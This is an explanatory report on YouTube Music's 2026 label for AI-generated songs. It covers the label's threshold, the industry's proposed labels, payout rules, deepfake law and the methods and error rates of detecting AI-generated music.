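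The total covers requests to streaming services in general, and Sony did not publish a figure for YouTube. It counts requests, so some of the songs may have stayed up, despite the title of the entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Sony Removes 135,000 AI-Generated Deepfake Songs Impersonating Artists* (2026). The entry adds that the fakes risked damaging artists' reputations, especially around new albums, when many fans are looking for music they have not heard before and a convincing fake is easier to pass off.

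Sony Music had requested takedowns of more than 135,000 AI deepfakes by March 2026, up from just over 75,000 a year earlier, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*. By 5 October 2026 the total had passed 260,000, according to 98.1 JJR's *Sony Music Seeks Removal of 260,000 AI Deepfakes*. Sony therefore averaged about 5,000 requests a month in the year to March, and about 19,000 a month after that.

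The increase could come from people making far more imitations, Sony getting better at finding them, or both. Sony decides what counts as an impersonation, and it was using the figures to seek support from lawmakers. The total excludes unsigned artists and those on other labels, and it doesn't measure how many people heard the songs. One fake Eminem track with 100,000 views may have misled more listeners than thousands of fakes that nobody played.

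### The law in the United States

The United States had no federal law aimed at AI copies of an artist's voice in mid-October 2026, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Laws by State* (2026). CaraComp sells face recognition software, but its description of the law is consistent with the progress of the bill below. Protection depends on state law, so the same song may be treated differently depending on where the artist, uploader or listener is. Tennessee extended its law to cover imitated voices in 2024. Court decisions provide some older protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a Ford commercial in which a former backing singer imitated her, even though Ford's advertising agency had permission to use the song. Some artists have begun to file trademarks based on their voices.

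The proposed NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control the use of their voice and appearance in digital replicas. The lawyer Donaldson (2026) explained that people and companies that made or distributed a replica without permission would be liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to get the bill through the full Senate on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it.

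Under the NO FAKES Act, a platform such as YouTube would be liable for hosting a digital replica if it knew the person imitated had not authorised it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* also lists a way for uploaders to contest removals, exclusions based on free speech, and technical changes to make the bill work for music streaming services. The bill would override future state laws on digital replicas.

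The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "digital fingerprint" as an identifier so specific to one piece of material that it could not realistically match another. Such a fingerprint can help a platform recognise a song when someone uploads it again, but it would not catch a new song in the same imitated voice. Making a new song with a generator takes little more effort than uploading the old one again.

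The bill covers voices and appearances, so it would help more against the fake Eminem song than against "Riding High". Lathe of Heaven would still have to rely on other laws, such as those on trademarks and fraud, because Maiberg's song did not copy anybody's voice.

### What an AI label adds

The label that YouTube Music introduced in October could have helped some of the people who congratulated Eminem. If the fake song had been in the music app with a label on the player screen, listeners could have learned that it was mainly AI-generated without having to listen for a plasticky voice.

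But an AI-generated song can also be authorised. The artists who took part in Dream Track agreed to let creators generate songs in imitations of their voices. The test for the label is how a song was made, regardless of permission. McNeal's example of a song that gets the label is one whose composition and vocals both came from an AI model. If a Dream Track artist released a mainly AI-generated single, it would meet the same test as a stranger's fake.

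A song can also imitate a singer's voice without permission even if it is not mainly AI-generated. Ghostwriter is generally understood to have written and performed "Heart on My Sleeve" and then used AI to turn the vocals into Drake's and The Weeknd's. Depending on how YouTube treats a converted voice, such a song might count as AI-assisted and go without a label. A song by a human impressionist would also have no label, even if somebody released it under the star's name. A listener who assumed that an unlabelled song was genuine would be wrong in both cases.

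An accurate label on a falsely credited song could even make things worse for the artist. If "Riding High" appeared on a band's page in YouTube Music with a notice that it was created primarily using generative AI, fans who trusted the page would probably conclude that the band had started releasing AI-generated music. The band might then have to deny using AI as well as get the song removed.

A label has some value as evidence. YouTube's rules on imitated voices apply to AI-generated or altered content, so an artist could cite YouTube's own label to support that part of a complaint. She would still have to show that the voice resembled hers and that she had not agreed to its use. A label would also not be enough under the NO FAKES Act, because a platform's liability would depend on whether it knew that a replica was unauthorised. YouTube would have to ask the artist whether she had given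 permission, ideally before the song appeared under her name.

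## What the October 2026 label shows and which songs get it

YouTube said in its announcement that it was adding the label because listeners "want transparency when they're hearing an AI-generated track", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *YouTube Music Begins Labelling AI-Generated Songs*. In the same announcement, YouTube praised generative AI for giving artists new ways to create and share music.

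### What listeners see

McNeal reported that tapping the label on the player screen opens a menu with text such as "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI". YouTube seems to have adapted this sentence from its video labels. MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* reports that the menu for video labels is called "How this was made" and reads "Sounds or visuals were altered or fully generated".

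The sentence in the music menu does not identify the model or the parts of the song it generated, so a listener cannot tell whether AI produced the singing, the drums or everything. ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) described the menu as an explanation of how AI was used in the song, but the text McNeal quoted explains much less. He gave it as an example, so some songs may have different wording.

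The sentence also doesn't show whether a record label declared the use of AI or YouTube's software detected it. Listeners might reasonably trust a declaration more, because a record label has little reason to call a human recording AI-generated, while software can do so by mistake.

McNeal and Li both report that the label appears on the player screen, and the launch reports do not mention one in search results, playlists or on artist pages. If it appears only on the player screen, a listener with a playlist of 50 unfamiliar songs has to start each one to find out which are AI-generated. Someone driving, or walking with the phone in a pocket, will probably not see the label. The subscriber who complained in January that six out of ten recommendations were "AI slop" could now confirm that suspicion, but only after each song had started playing.

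### What "primarily" covers

YouTube's threshold for the label is that a song was "created primarily using generative AI". Li said this includes "using a generative model to create the composition and vocals", so other kinds of song may qualify too. The launch reports give no percentage and no list of parts that AI must have made.

"Primarily" could refer to the sound or to the creative work behind it. If a songwriter spends a month writing a song's words and melody, then has a generator perform it in a minute, nearly all the sound is synthetic, but she did most of the creative work.

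An AI-generated cover would not fully match YouTube's example, which mentions both composition and vocals. In 2026, musicians and producers in Australia wondered whether generative AI had made a hit cover of "Like a Prayer" with more than 35 million streams on Spotify, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here*. Experts pointed to its "highly compressed" audio, which suggests AI but doesn't prove it. If a model did produce the recording, the composition would still be the one Madonna released in 1989. YouTube would presumably label such a cover anyway, since a model would have made every sound in it.

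The menu's wording is much broader than the threshold. AI "alters" the audio whenever it removes hiss from an old tape or corrects a flat note, but few people would call the result an AI-generated song. The menu probably describes songs that have already met the "primarily" threshold, in wording taken from a label for all kinds of video. If so, the wording is little help in working out which songs qualify. Listeners also can't tell from it whether AI changed a human performance or the song never had one.

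Some press summaries also described a lower threshold than YouTube did. In *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, Flynn (2026) wrote that YouTube labels songs when AI played "a significant role", which could include a song that a band wrote and recorded itself except for a generated string section. In *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, Boles (2026) presented a similar phrase as an extension of the October labels. But Boles relied on Flynn's interview with YouTube, and Flynn described labelling that was already under way. Both phrases are more likely to be loose summaries of the October threshold than evidence of a new one.

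YouTube's instructions for music companies are more detailed. They divide recordings into fully generated, partly generated and free of generative material, according to GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026). A fully generated song should clearly get the label, and a song without generative material should not. The partly generated category could include both a song with one generated violin and a song in which everything except the tambourine is generated. Which of these songs get the label depends on what "primarily" means.

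GeekRadar reported that a music video with generated pictures and entirely human-performed audio also counts as partly generated. If YouTube Music carried the video's AI label over to the song, the menu's statement about "this audio" would be false.

### The music industry's two labels

In the summer of 2026, several organisations proposed two labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", which would look and work much like the parental advisory sticker that has marked explicit lyrics for more than 35 years. The organisations included the RIAA, which represents American record companies; the IFPI, its international counterpart; the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys; and SAG-AFTRA, an American performers' union.

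A capital "AI" would mark an AI-Generated song, in which AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". This includes songs with generated lead vocals or key instrumental performances. A lower-case "ai" would mark an AI-Assisted song, which is "created substantially by humans" but uses generative AI for some "expressive elements". The two marks might be hard to tell apart on a small screen.

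"Primary portion" is close to YouTube's "primarily", so YouTube Music's single label roughly matches the capital "AI". The industry's definition is more useful for borderline songs because it specifies which parts count most. A generated lead vocal is enough for the capital "AI", whoever wrote the song and played the instruments. That would settle the "Like a Prayer" case if the singing turned out to be generated.

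YouTube Music has no equivalent of the lower-case label, so a song with a generated choir in the background would probably go unlabelled, as would a song with no AI in it. Vikki Oakley of the IFPI and Mitch Glazier of the RIAA said fans wanted to know "whether and how" artists had used generative AI. For songs above its threshold, YouTube's label shows that AI was used but gives very little information about how.

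A second label would help listeners who object to any generated sound, but it could also become very common. Boles cited a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists said they used AI somewhere in their process. Many of those uses would not count, because the industry's definition requires generative AI in the expressive parts of a recording. Still, a musician who had generated four bars of strings might not want an "ai" mark on the song. Each new mark also depends on someone declaring or detecting a smaller use of AI.

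When Smithsonian magazine covered the proposal, it was unclear whether any streaming service or distributor would adopt the labels.

### Five songs under both schemes

| Song | YouTube Music's label | Basis for that answer | Industry's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made entirely from a prompt | Yes | YouTube's own example | AI-Generated |
| Human lyrics, generated music and singing | Almost certainly | Close to YouTube's example | AI-Generated |
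| Human performance with an AI-cloned voice | Unclear | Inference | Probably AI-Generated |
| Human song with one generated instrument | Probably not | Inference from "primarily" | Usually AI-Assisted |
| Human song with AI mastering | No | Inference from YouTube's guide for music companies | Probably none |

**A song made entirely from a prompt** gets the label. A country ballad that someone requests from Suno qualifies because a model created both the composition and the vocals. YouTube's guide for music companies counts a track as fully generated even if a person refined it over several prompts. The label would also apply to the generated songs of Velvet Sundown, an invented band that passed 1.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025.

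**Human lyrics with generated music and singing.** A poet could use Suno to turn a poem into a finished song without singing or playing anything herself. In music publishing, "composition" normally covers the lyrics as well as the tune, so she could argue that she wrote part of it. The song would probably still get the label, because a model made the music and all of the sound. Under the industry's scheme, the generated lead vocal alone would make the song AI-Generated.

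**A human performance with an AI-cloned voice.** Ghostwriter's "Heart on My Sleeve" is the best-known song of this type. The software changed the sound of his voice, but the melody, timing and phrasing are still his. YouTube's example does not cover this. YouTube's word "altered" describes the song well, but "primarily" seems too strong if musicians also played all the instruments. Under the industry's scheme, the answer depends on whether a converted vocal counts as a generated one. It probably does, since the voice listeners hear is synthetic.

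A singer who uses a clone of her own voice raises the same question. YouTube does not require uploaders to disclose cloning their own voice for voiceovers or dubs, but the exemption does not mention singing.

When a voice is cloned without permission, the label matters less than a tool that YouTube announced on 4 December. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026) wrote that YouTube was starting to roll out detection of singing voices. As with faces, artists who have signed up can request removal of a match or leave it up. Unlike with Content ID, they cannot yet earn money from matches. Because the tool looks for a resemblance, it could in principle catch a song like Ghostwriter's even if the song did not count as "primarily" AI. The announcement included no date for full access and, according to Boles, reports included no accuracy figures.

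A human song with one generated instrument should fall below the threshold for a label, because the label is for songs that are "primarily" AI-generated and people made most of what the listener hears. YouTube's guide gives a nearly identical example, in which an artist records her own singing and instruments over a generated string section, and treats the track as partly generated. However, the guide's categories do not themselves decide who gets a label.

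The label could depend on which instrument is generated. In a ballad for voice and piano, a generated piano part is all of the accompaniment. Under the industry's scheme, it would probably count as a key instrumental performance and make the whole song AI-Generated, even though a person wrote and sang it. It is unclear whether the song would meet YouTube's threshold.

**AI mastering.** Mastering adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished recording without adding notes or singing. YouTube's guide lists automated mastering as non-generative, along with standard pitch correction on a few notes of a recorded vocal, so neither should lead to a label. The industry's lower-case mark probably would not apply either, because mastering does not generate an expressive part of the song. Musicians might still call the song AI-assisted in the ordinary sense, which is broader than the industry's definition.

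### Recommendations and payment

At launch, the label had no announced effect on how often YouTube Music recommended a song or how much the song earned. McNeal reported that YouTube was applying the same principles it uses for video labels. Under those principles, a label alone does not change a video's recommendations or earnings.

On 4 December YouTube announced that it was excluding "fully AI" tracks from the payouts funded by YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. The excluded tracks stay on the service, and Flynn reported that they might still earn advertising revenue.

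The label is for songs that are primarily AI-generated, while the new rule withholds subscription money only from songs that are fully generated. An otherwise generated ballad with a real guitar solo should get the label but could still earn subscription money. Boles expected uploaders to take advantage of this by adding a human vocal or a sampled instrument. Subscribers therefore cannot tell from the label whether any of their money goes to the song.

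The payout rule also gives record labels and distributors a reason not to declare that a song is fully generated. In October the declaration carried no penalty under YouTube's rules, but it can now cost the song its share of subscription income. Leaving the field blank does not reliably avoid this loss, because YouTube can classify the track itself. A false claim that the song is only partly generated may be harder to disprove.

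YouTube has separately been recommending low-quality AI music less often, in the music app and on the main site. Flynn's report does not explain how YouTube measures quality or whether a label counts against a song. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with the recorded music industry, told Flynn that using AI to assist with music "doesn't mean that you shouldn't appear on recommendations". YouTube could presumably recommend a labelled song as often as before if it considers the song good enough.

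### The main YouTube app

Free Press Journal reported in October that the labels would reach the main YouTube app "soon", and ROMBO Magazine noted that YouTube had given no date. Many people listen to music in the main app without opening YouTube Music.

According to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*, which cited the trade publication Deadline, songs labelled in YouTube Music would also be marked when they appeared in videos in the regular app. The label could therefore appear on other people's uploads. It would make sense on a fan's lyric video for an AI-generated ballad. A cooking video with the same ballad playing quietly in the background is a harder case, because uploaders do not have to disclose background music, and a prominent AI label might make viewers think the cook was generated too.

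There was no public sign by 5 December that the song labels had reached the main YouTube app. Reporting on YouTube's announcement the day before, Flynn mentioned labels only on YouTube Music, as did GeekRadar and Boles. YouTube may have begun testing them more widely without saying so. Some music videos in the main app have AI labels, but these can come from the video rules of May 2026.

### Reactions

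Journalists mostly welcomed the label and wanted more. Bonk (2026) wrote in *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content*, "Now please let us hide all of it." ROMBO Magazine cited a TechCrunch report that YouTube was working on a filter. The A.V. Club called the label "genuinely welcome" but very little and very late, and blamed Google for helping to create the problem. ROMBO Magazine objected that a label does not stop people from making AI music, uploading it or getting paid for it, though the point about payment became less true in December.

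Bonnett (2026) was more positive, writing in *YouTube Is Tackling A Big Problem With Music Transparency* that fans, artists and the music industry all agreed that something needed to change. They could agree on that without agreeing that this label solves the problem. One YouTube Music listener, quoted by BGR before the launch, feared it would become "harder and harder to find new small artists" because AI would take up all the space. A notice on the player screen might help that listener skip a generated song, but it would not replace the song with one by a small artist.

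Artists and record companies said more publicly about the December measures. Michael Nash of Universal Music called the exclusion from subscription payouts "a very meaningful step", and the singer Daddy Yankee said voice detection would let artists "keep control over what is truly theirs". Neither statement mentions the label, and YouTube published both in its announcement, so they are not a fair sample of industry opinion.

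## How AI-generated tracks are identified

When the label launched, McNeal reported that YouTube works with music companies and runs its own detection software. A song can therefore get the label even if nobody involved in the upload disclosed using AI. YouTube has published little else about how it decides whether to label a particular song.

Press accounts differ over what the music companies contribute. Free Press Journal wrote that YouTube relies on "its own detection tools and those made by its music partners", which would mean that record labels and distributors supply detection software. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a different list, reported by the Financial Times: YouTube's own technology, disclosures and digital watermarks.

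The Financial Times was describing how YouTube finds fully AI tracks for its new payout rule, but YouTube would have little reason to build a separate system for the label. YouTube's guide for music companies also categorizes recordings by how much of each was generated by AI, which suggests that it expects those companies to declare AI use. So the partners almost certainly supply disclosures. The only evidence that they also supply detection tools is one loosely worded sentence in an agency report.

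Disclosure and detection can overlap because some distributors check their customers' uploads with their own software. Believe, a French distributor, announced a tool called AI Radar in 2023 and said it recognised AI-made recordings with 98% accuracy. If a distributor's software flags a song and the distributor then marks it as AI-generated, YouTube receives a disclosure based on detection.

### What YouTube has not disclosed

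YouTube has not explained what its music detection software measures, which generators it can recognise, or whether it checks the whole catalogue or only newly delivered tracks. When it began detecting AI in videos in May, YouTube mentioned only "new internal signals". It has published no error rates for songs, so nobody outside the company can tell how many labels are wrong or missing.

It is also unclear what happens when the sources disagree, such as when a distributor declares that people made a song but YouTube's software classifies it as AI-generated. For videos, a creator's correction usually overrides the software, but a C2PA record of full AI generation overrides the creator. McNeal reported that labels on music follow the same principles as labels on videos. If YouTube applies those principles literally, a distributor could remove an accurate label by denying that AI was used. YouTube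 presumably overrules distributors in some cases, because otherwise a false declaration would also get around the payout rule.

Apple relies more on record labels and distributors to identify AI songs. Houghton (2026) reports in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* that when journalists pointed out unlabelled AI songs on Apple Music, the company said it was asking the songs' labels and distributors to review them and confirm the result by adding AI tags.

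YouTube has not described an appeal process for musicians whose delivered songs are labeled by mistake. Video creators can correct a label themselves, but a musician would probably have to ask her distributor to correct the delivery or contact YouTube for her. KBY Technologies' *YouTube Excludes Fully AI Music From Subscription Payouts* (2026) predicted that the appeal route will matter more than the payout rule if the rule catches human-made songs.

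The first outside evidence of mistakes came on 7 December, when the Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies. Lee (2026) reported in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* that well-known AI acts such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had unlabelled songs on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. Houghton added that the same release could have a label on one service and none on another. YouTube updated the tracks the journalists had flagged.

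The misses are more worrying because some of the unlabelled songs had millions of plays, and a service has more reason to check popular songs than obscure ones. But neither article gives the number of songs that the services labelled correctly, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate. The study also comes from a company that competes with AI-generated music.

### Disclosure in delivery metadata

Distributors send a song's credits in a structured file, usually in a format defined by DDEX, a standards organisation whose members include record companies and streaming services. In September 2025 Spotify said it would support new DDEX credits for AI, which record whether AI contributed to the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe were among the first companies to say they would supply these credits.

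If the maker of the country ballad declares on her distributor's form that AI produced the vocals and the instruments, the distributor's software writes her answer into the delivery file, and the streaming service applies its own rule to it. Her song is easy to classify because she declared both. If she had declared only the instruments, the service could not tell from her answer whether AI produced a few bars of strings or the complete backing track, and YouTube would need more information to decide whether the song was "primarily" AI.

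According to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*, Spotify's Gustav Söderström said the credits were meant to get artists and labels "to put in the metadata how it was created", and that Spotify would then show this to listeners.

Disclosure requires the uploader, the distributor and the service to cooperate. If a distributor doesn't ask about AI on its form, it collects no answers, even from honest customers. An artist can also give a wrong answer in good faith, for example a rapper who buys a backing track online without knowing that the seller generated it with AI. Songs delivered before the AI fields existed have no answer unless someone adds one later.

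Services must then decide how to treat songs without an AI tag. Weatherbed reports in *Apple Music adds optional labels for AI songs and visuals* that Apple assumes these songs involved no AI. If a distributor doesn't tag a generated song, listeners therefore see no label, just as they would for a song recorded by a band. Houghton reported that Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the Guardian that the platforms' approach was "very permissive".

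Some facts about a song can only come from the people who made it. Audio analysis cannot show whether a person wrote the lyrics of an AI-generated song, or whether a singer agreed to have her voice cloned.

### Signed records and watermarks

Provenance data records how a file was made, either in information attached to the file or in a signal hidden in the sound.

Using C2PA, the standard YouTube already uses for videos, a music generator can attach a short record to a song stating that AI made the audio. The generator adds a hash, a string of characters that changes if the audio changes, and signs the record with a secret digital key. A streaming service can then check the signature to see who issued the record, and recalculate the hash to see whether the record still matches the audio.

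This works well as long as the record stays with the file. If a musician opens the song in editing software and exports it again, the new file will usually have no record unless the software supports C2PA. Distributors also convert files into the formats that each service requires, which can remove the record. Because most human recordings have no record either, a missing one is not evidence of how a song was made.

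A watermark is part of the sound. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, converts the audio into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds a faint pattern to the picture and converts it back into sound. People cannot hear the pattern, but SynthID's detection software can find it. Google says it designed the watermark to survive MP3 compression, added noise and changes of speed. It also says it uses the watermark in music from Lyria, its music generator.

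A service needs help from the company that made the generator to use its watermark. Google owns both Lyria and YouTube, so YouTube should be able to recognise Lyria songs without outside help. Suno said in 2024 that it put its own inaudible watermark into its songs, but YouTube would need access to Suno's detection software to read it. The Financial Times did not specify which watermarks YouTube checks. People who run a freely available music model on their own computers may use no watermark.

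A watermark is also weak evidence of how much of a song AI made. Google's detector can identify which parts of a recording contain SynthID. But if a band plays over a Lyria string section throughout a song, the detector could find the watermark in every part, even though people performed most of what listeners hear.

### The European Union's marking rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems put on the market from that date. A 2026 amendment gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply.

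Companies outside Europe have to comply if they offer their generators there. The marks must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts AI that assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. Noise removal would probably be exempt.

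Suno released v6 on 9 September, after the first date, so it may have had to mark its songs from the day of release. Lawyers could dispute whether a new model inside an existing product counts as a new system. Either way, the later deadline has now passed as well.

The marking rule applies to the company that provides the generator. It does not require YouTube Music to look for the marks or to show listeners a label when it finds them. It also does not help identify songs generated before the deadlines, including many of the 42 million AI-generated tracks that Deezer had counted by August.

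### How software recognises generated audio

A classifier is software that analyzes a finished recording and scores how likely it is that an AI model produced it. It needs no cooperation from the uploader, the distributor or the company that runs the generator.

Developers start with a large collection of songs that they know to be either AI-generated or made by people. They cut the songs into short pieces and turn each piece into a picture called a spectrogram. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, converts each picture into a score between 0 and 1. The scores are roughly random at first, but training repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that generated pieces score higher and human ones lower. The developers then test the network on songs that were not used in training.

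A service that uses the classifier can average the scores for all the pieces of a song and treat the song as AI-generated if the average is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. With a higher threshold, the service mislabels fewer human-made songs but misses more AI-generated ones.

If most of the AI-generated songs used to train a network were pop and most of the human ones were jazz, the network could get good results by separating pop from jazz. It would then flag pop songs by human singers as AI-generated. Deezer researchers Darius Afchar, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal and Romain Hennequin presented a way to avoid this problem in their 2025 paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*.

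In one study, researchers trained a neural network to distinguish real recordings from artificial copies. They took the recordings from the Free Music Archive, a public collection that researchers often use, and copied each one with an autoencoder, which compresses audio into a compact code and then rebuilds the sound from it. Many song generators also use a decoder to turn a code into sound as their last step. Because each copy had the same tune, singer and style as the original, the network could tell them apart only by the traces the decoder had left. Its accuracy was 99.8%.

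The researchers stressed that such a score was "not the end of the story". The artificial examples were copies of human songs, not new songs from Suno or Udio, and the test used decoders already used in the network's training.

### Where the traces come from

In a second paper from 2025, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal, Hennequin and Kamil Akesbi proved mathematically where one kind of trace comes from. A decoder stretches a short series of numbers into the tens of thousands of numbers per second that make up digital audio. It commonly does this in several steps, using layers called deconvolutions.

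Suppose one of these layers converts 11,025 numbers per second into 44,100, the rate used on CDs. It can insert three zeros after each number and then smooth the result with a filter learned in training. If the input contains a steady stretch such as 1, 1, 1, the layer first turns it into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The steady signal has become a pulse that repeats 11,025 times a second, which is a tone at 11,025 hertz.

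Inserting zeros copies the spectrum of the input at regular intervals. If the input has *r* numbers per second, the steady part of the signal, at 0 hertz, reappears at *r*, 2*r*, 3*r* and so on, up to half the output rate. The filter weakens these copies but seldom removes them completely. They remain as small, narrow peaks at predictable frequencies, usually too faint to notice.

The positions of the peaks depend on how the engineers arranged the layers, not on the music used for training. Two models with the same layers should leave peaks in the same places even if one was trained on opera and the other on heavy metal.

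The researchers used this to build a much simpler detector. It averages the spectrum over the whole song, subtracts the smooth background to leave only narrow peaks, and compares their pattern with those of known generators. The method was more than 99% accurate in several tests, about as good as a large neural network, and the experiments included music from Suno and Udio. A person can also inspect the result, so a musician who disputes a flag could in principle ask to see the peaks. A neural network's score alone wouldn't show her why the song was flagged.

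The same finding suggests how a human song could be flagged by mistake. Musicians use neural networks to separate a voice from an old recording or repair damaged audio, and some of these tools also rebuild sound with layers that stretch a signal. For the 2023 release "Now and Then", the surviving Beatles used machine learning to extract John Lennon's voice from a home demo. Lennon's performance is human, but a tool of this kind could leave traces like those of a generator. The Deezer papers do not show that detectors flag such songs, and a well-trained detector might learn to tell them apart from generated ones.

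### New generators, altered audio and mixed songs

Detectors do worse on generators missing from their training data. In the first Deezer paper, a network trained on one family of decoders often failed on another. The Fourier paper helps explain this, since a different arrangement of layers moves the peaks. Suno replaced its older models with v6, so a detector that relied on the older models' peaks would work on v6 only if Suno kept the same arrangement of layers.

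Larger datasets have made it easier to measure how well detectors work. *SONICS*, a dataset that Rahman and colleagues first released in 2024, has more than 97,000 songs, about 49,000 of them from Suno and Udio. It let researchers train detectors on whole songs rather than short clips. Batra and colleagues reported in *Melody or Machine* (2025) that the SONICS detector lost much of its accuracy on newer and more varied generators. They built a test collection of more than 130,000 songs, including some from generators they had kept out of training.

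Their own detector compares two analyses of each song, on the theory that generated singing and generated instruments do not quite fit together. It scored 0.925 out of a possible 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of AI songs a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. That is a good result on a hard test but clearly worse than the 99.8% accuracy from the first Deezer experiment, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

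Changes to the audio can also weaken the traces. In the first Deezer paper, some ordinary kinds of processing that a song might go through after its creation sharply reduced accuracy. Developers can add processed songs to the training data, but this mainly helps with changes they have thought of. Houghton reported that Deezer told the Guardian that uploaders sometimes use special tools to remove AI traces and that a future update would probably catch the songs in question. The leaked study had rated Deezer the most consistent of the services at labelling.

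AI-generated music is even harder to identify when it plays in the background. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, a 2026 paper, tested detectors on human-made and Suno-generated music mixed with the other sounds of a television programme. Detectors that did well on complete songs had F1 scores below 60% when the music was short or played quietly behind speech. YouTube will face this problem if it extends the labels to ordinary videos.

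Some of Deezer's researchers have tried to detect AI-generated songs from their lyrics instead of their sound. In *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025), Frohmann and colleagues transcribed each song's lyrics with speech recognition and then classified the text. This method held up better than audio detectors when they altered the sound or switched to a different generator. It cannot work on instrumentals, and it would presumably miss a generated song with lyrics written by a person. It could also flag a singer who used a chatbot to write the lyrics but recorded the song herself.

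Most of these tests sort songs into human-made and AI-generated, with no category for songs that are partly both. Deezer's published counts likewise cover only fully AI-generated tracks. A score of 0.6 means that the classifier is unsure, not that AI made 60% of the song. A human ballad with AI-generated strings might score anywhere from low to high, depending on how loud the strings are and what the training data contained.

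"Heart on My Sleeve" would be especially hard to classify, because voice-conversion software can leave synthetic traces in a human performance. Even a perfect detector of synthetic sound would not show whether such a song counts as "primarily" AI. Pritchard (2026) noted in *YouTube Cuts Fully AI-Generated Music From Subscription Payouts* that YouTube's December post does not define "fully AI" either.

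### How a 1% error rate plays out

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about a large share of the songs it flags if few of the songs it checks are AI-generated. In a hypothetical example that does not describe YouTube's software, a detector catches 99% of AI-generated songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

The first column uses numbers close to Deezer's daily deliveries in April 2026. The second uses a hypothetical catalogue in which only 2% of songs are AI-generated.

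| | One day's uploads | Older catalogue |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-generated songs | 75,000 | 2,000 |
| Human-made songs | 95,500 | 98,000 |
| AI songs flagged | 74,250 | 1,980 |
| AI songs missed | 750 | 20 |
| Human songs flagged | 955 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98.7% | 66.9% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. Among the uploads, the 955 false positives are a small part of more than 75,000 flags. The catalogue has far fewer AI songs to find, so the 980 false positives make up a third of its flags, and a third of the songs labelled there would be human-made.

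If the detector wrongly flagged one human song in a thousand, the catalogue would have 98 false positives, and about 95% of the flags would be right. The false positive rate matters more than the headline accuracy for a service with tens of millions of older songs. Even at one in a thousand, the detector would wrongly flag close to 100,000 songs in a catalogue of 100 million mostly human songs.

YouTube could quite easily measure part of its false-positive rate by running its detector on untouched recordings from 1995. No modern song generator existed then, so every flag would be a mistake. The results would not fully apply to new music, which producers make with different tools, but they would be more informative than publishing nothing, as YouTube has done so far.

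A second check also helps. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag only about 10 of the 98,000 human songs, and more than 99% of the songs flagged twice would be AI-generated. But two detectors trained on similar music tend to make some of the same mistakes. A distributor's disclosure or a watermark is a better second source because it does not depend on the same features of the sound. YouTube therefore has good reason to combine several sources, provided it has a sensible rule for when they disagree.

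People could not check every flag. Listening to 75,205 songs for three minutes each would take about 3,760 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 470 people. A service could have staff review only the flags that artists dispute and those on songs with many plays, which would at least have caught some of the acts in the leaked study.

### What mistakes cost

A false positive used to mainly affect a human musician's reputation. Fans who see the label may think she did not sing on her own record, and she may find it hard to prove that she did. Recording sessions leave evidence such as separate vocal takes and project files, but YouTube has not told musicians whether it would accept such evidence.

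Under the payout rule YouTube announced in December, a wrong "fully AI" classification could also cost a singer her subscription income. If she earns $200 a month from subscriptions and $40 from advertising, she could lose the $200. YouTube has not said whether it would repay the money after a successful appeal. A song wrongly classified as partly AI-generated would keep its subscription income, so fewer songs should wrongly lose income than wrongly receive a label.

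KBY Technologies argued that labels and payout rules "can tolerate some errors" because people can still hear a mislabelled song, whereas a ban would remove it. This is true for listeners, but an independent musician who wrongly loses most of her streaming income for three months may be little better off than if her song were banned. YouTube could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence to withhold money than to show a label, but it has not said whether it does.

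The launch coverage and the December reports on the leak do not describe any human musician whose song YouTube Music labelled by mistake. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. The label was less than eight weeks old at the time, and artists may not check how their own songs appear in the app. A musician with a few hundred listeners would also struggle to interest a journalist. The leaked study was designed to find missing labels, so it could not have found wrong ones.

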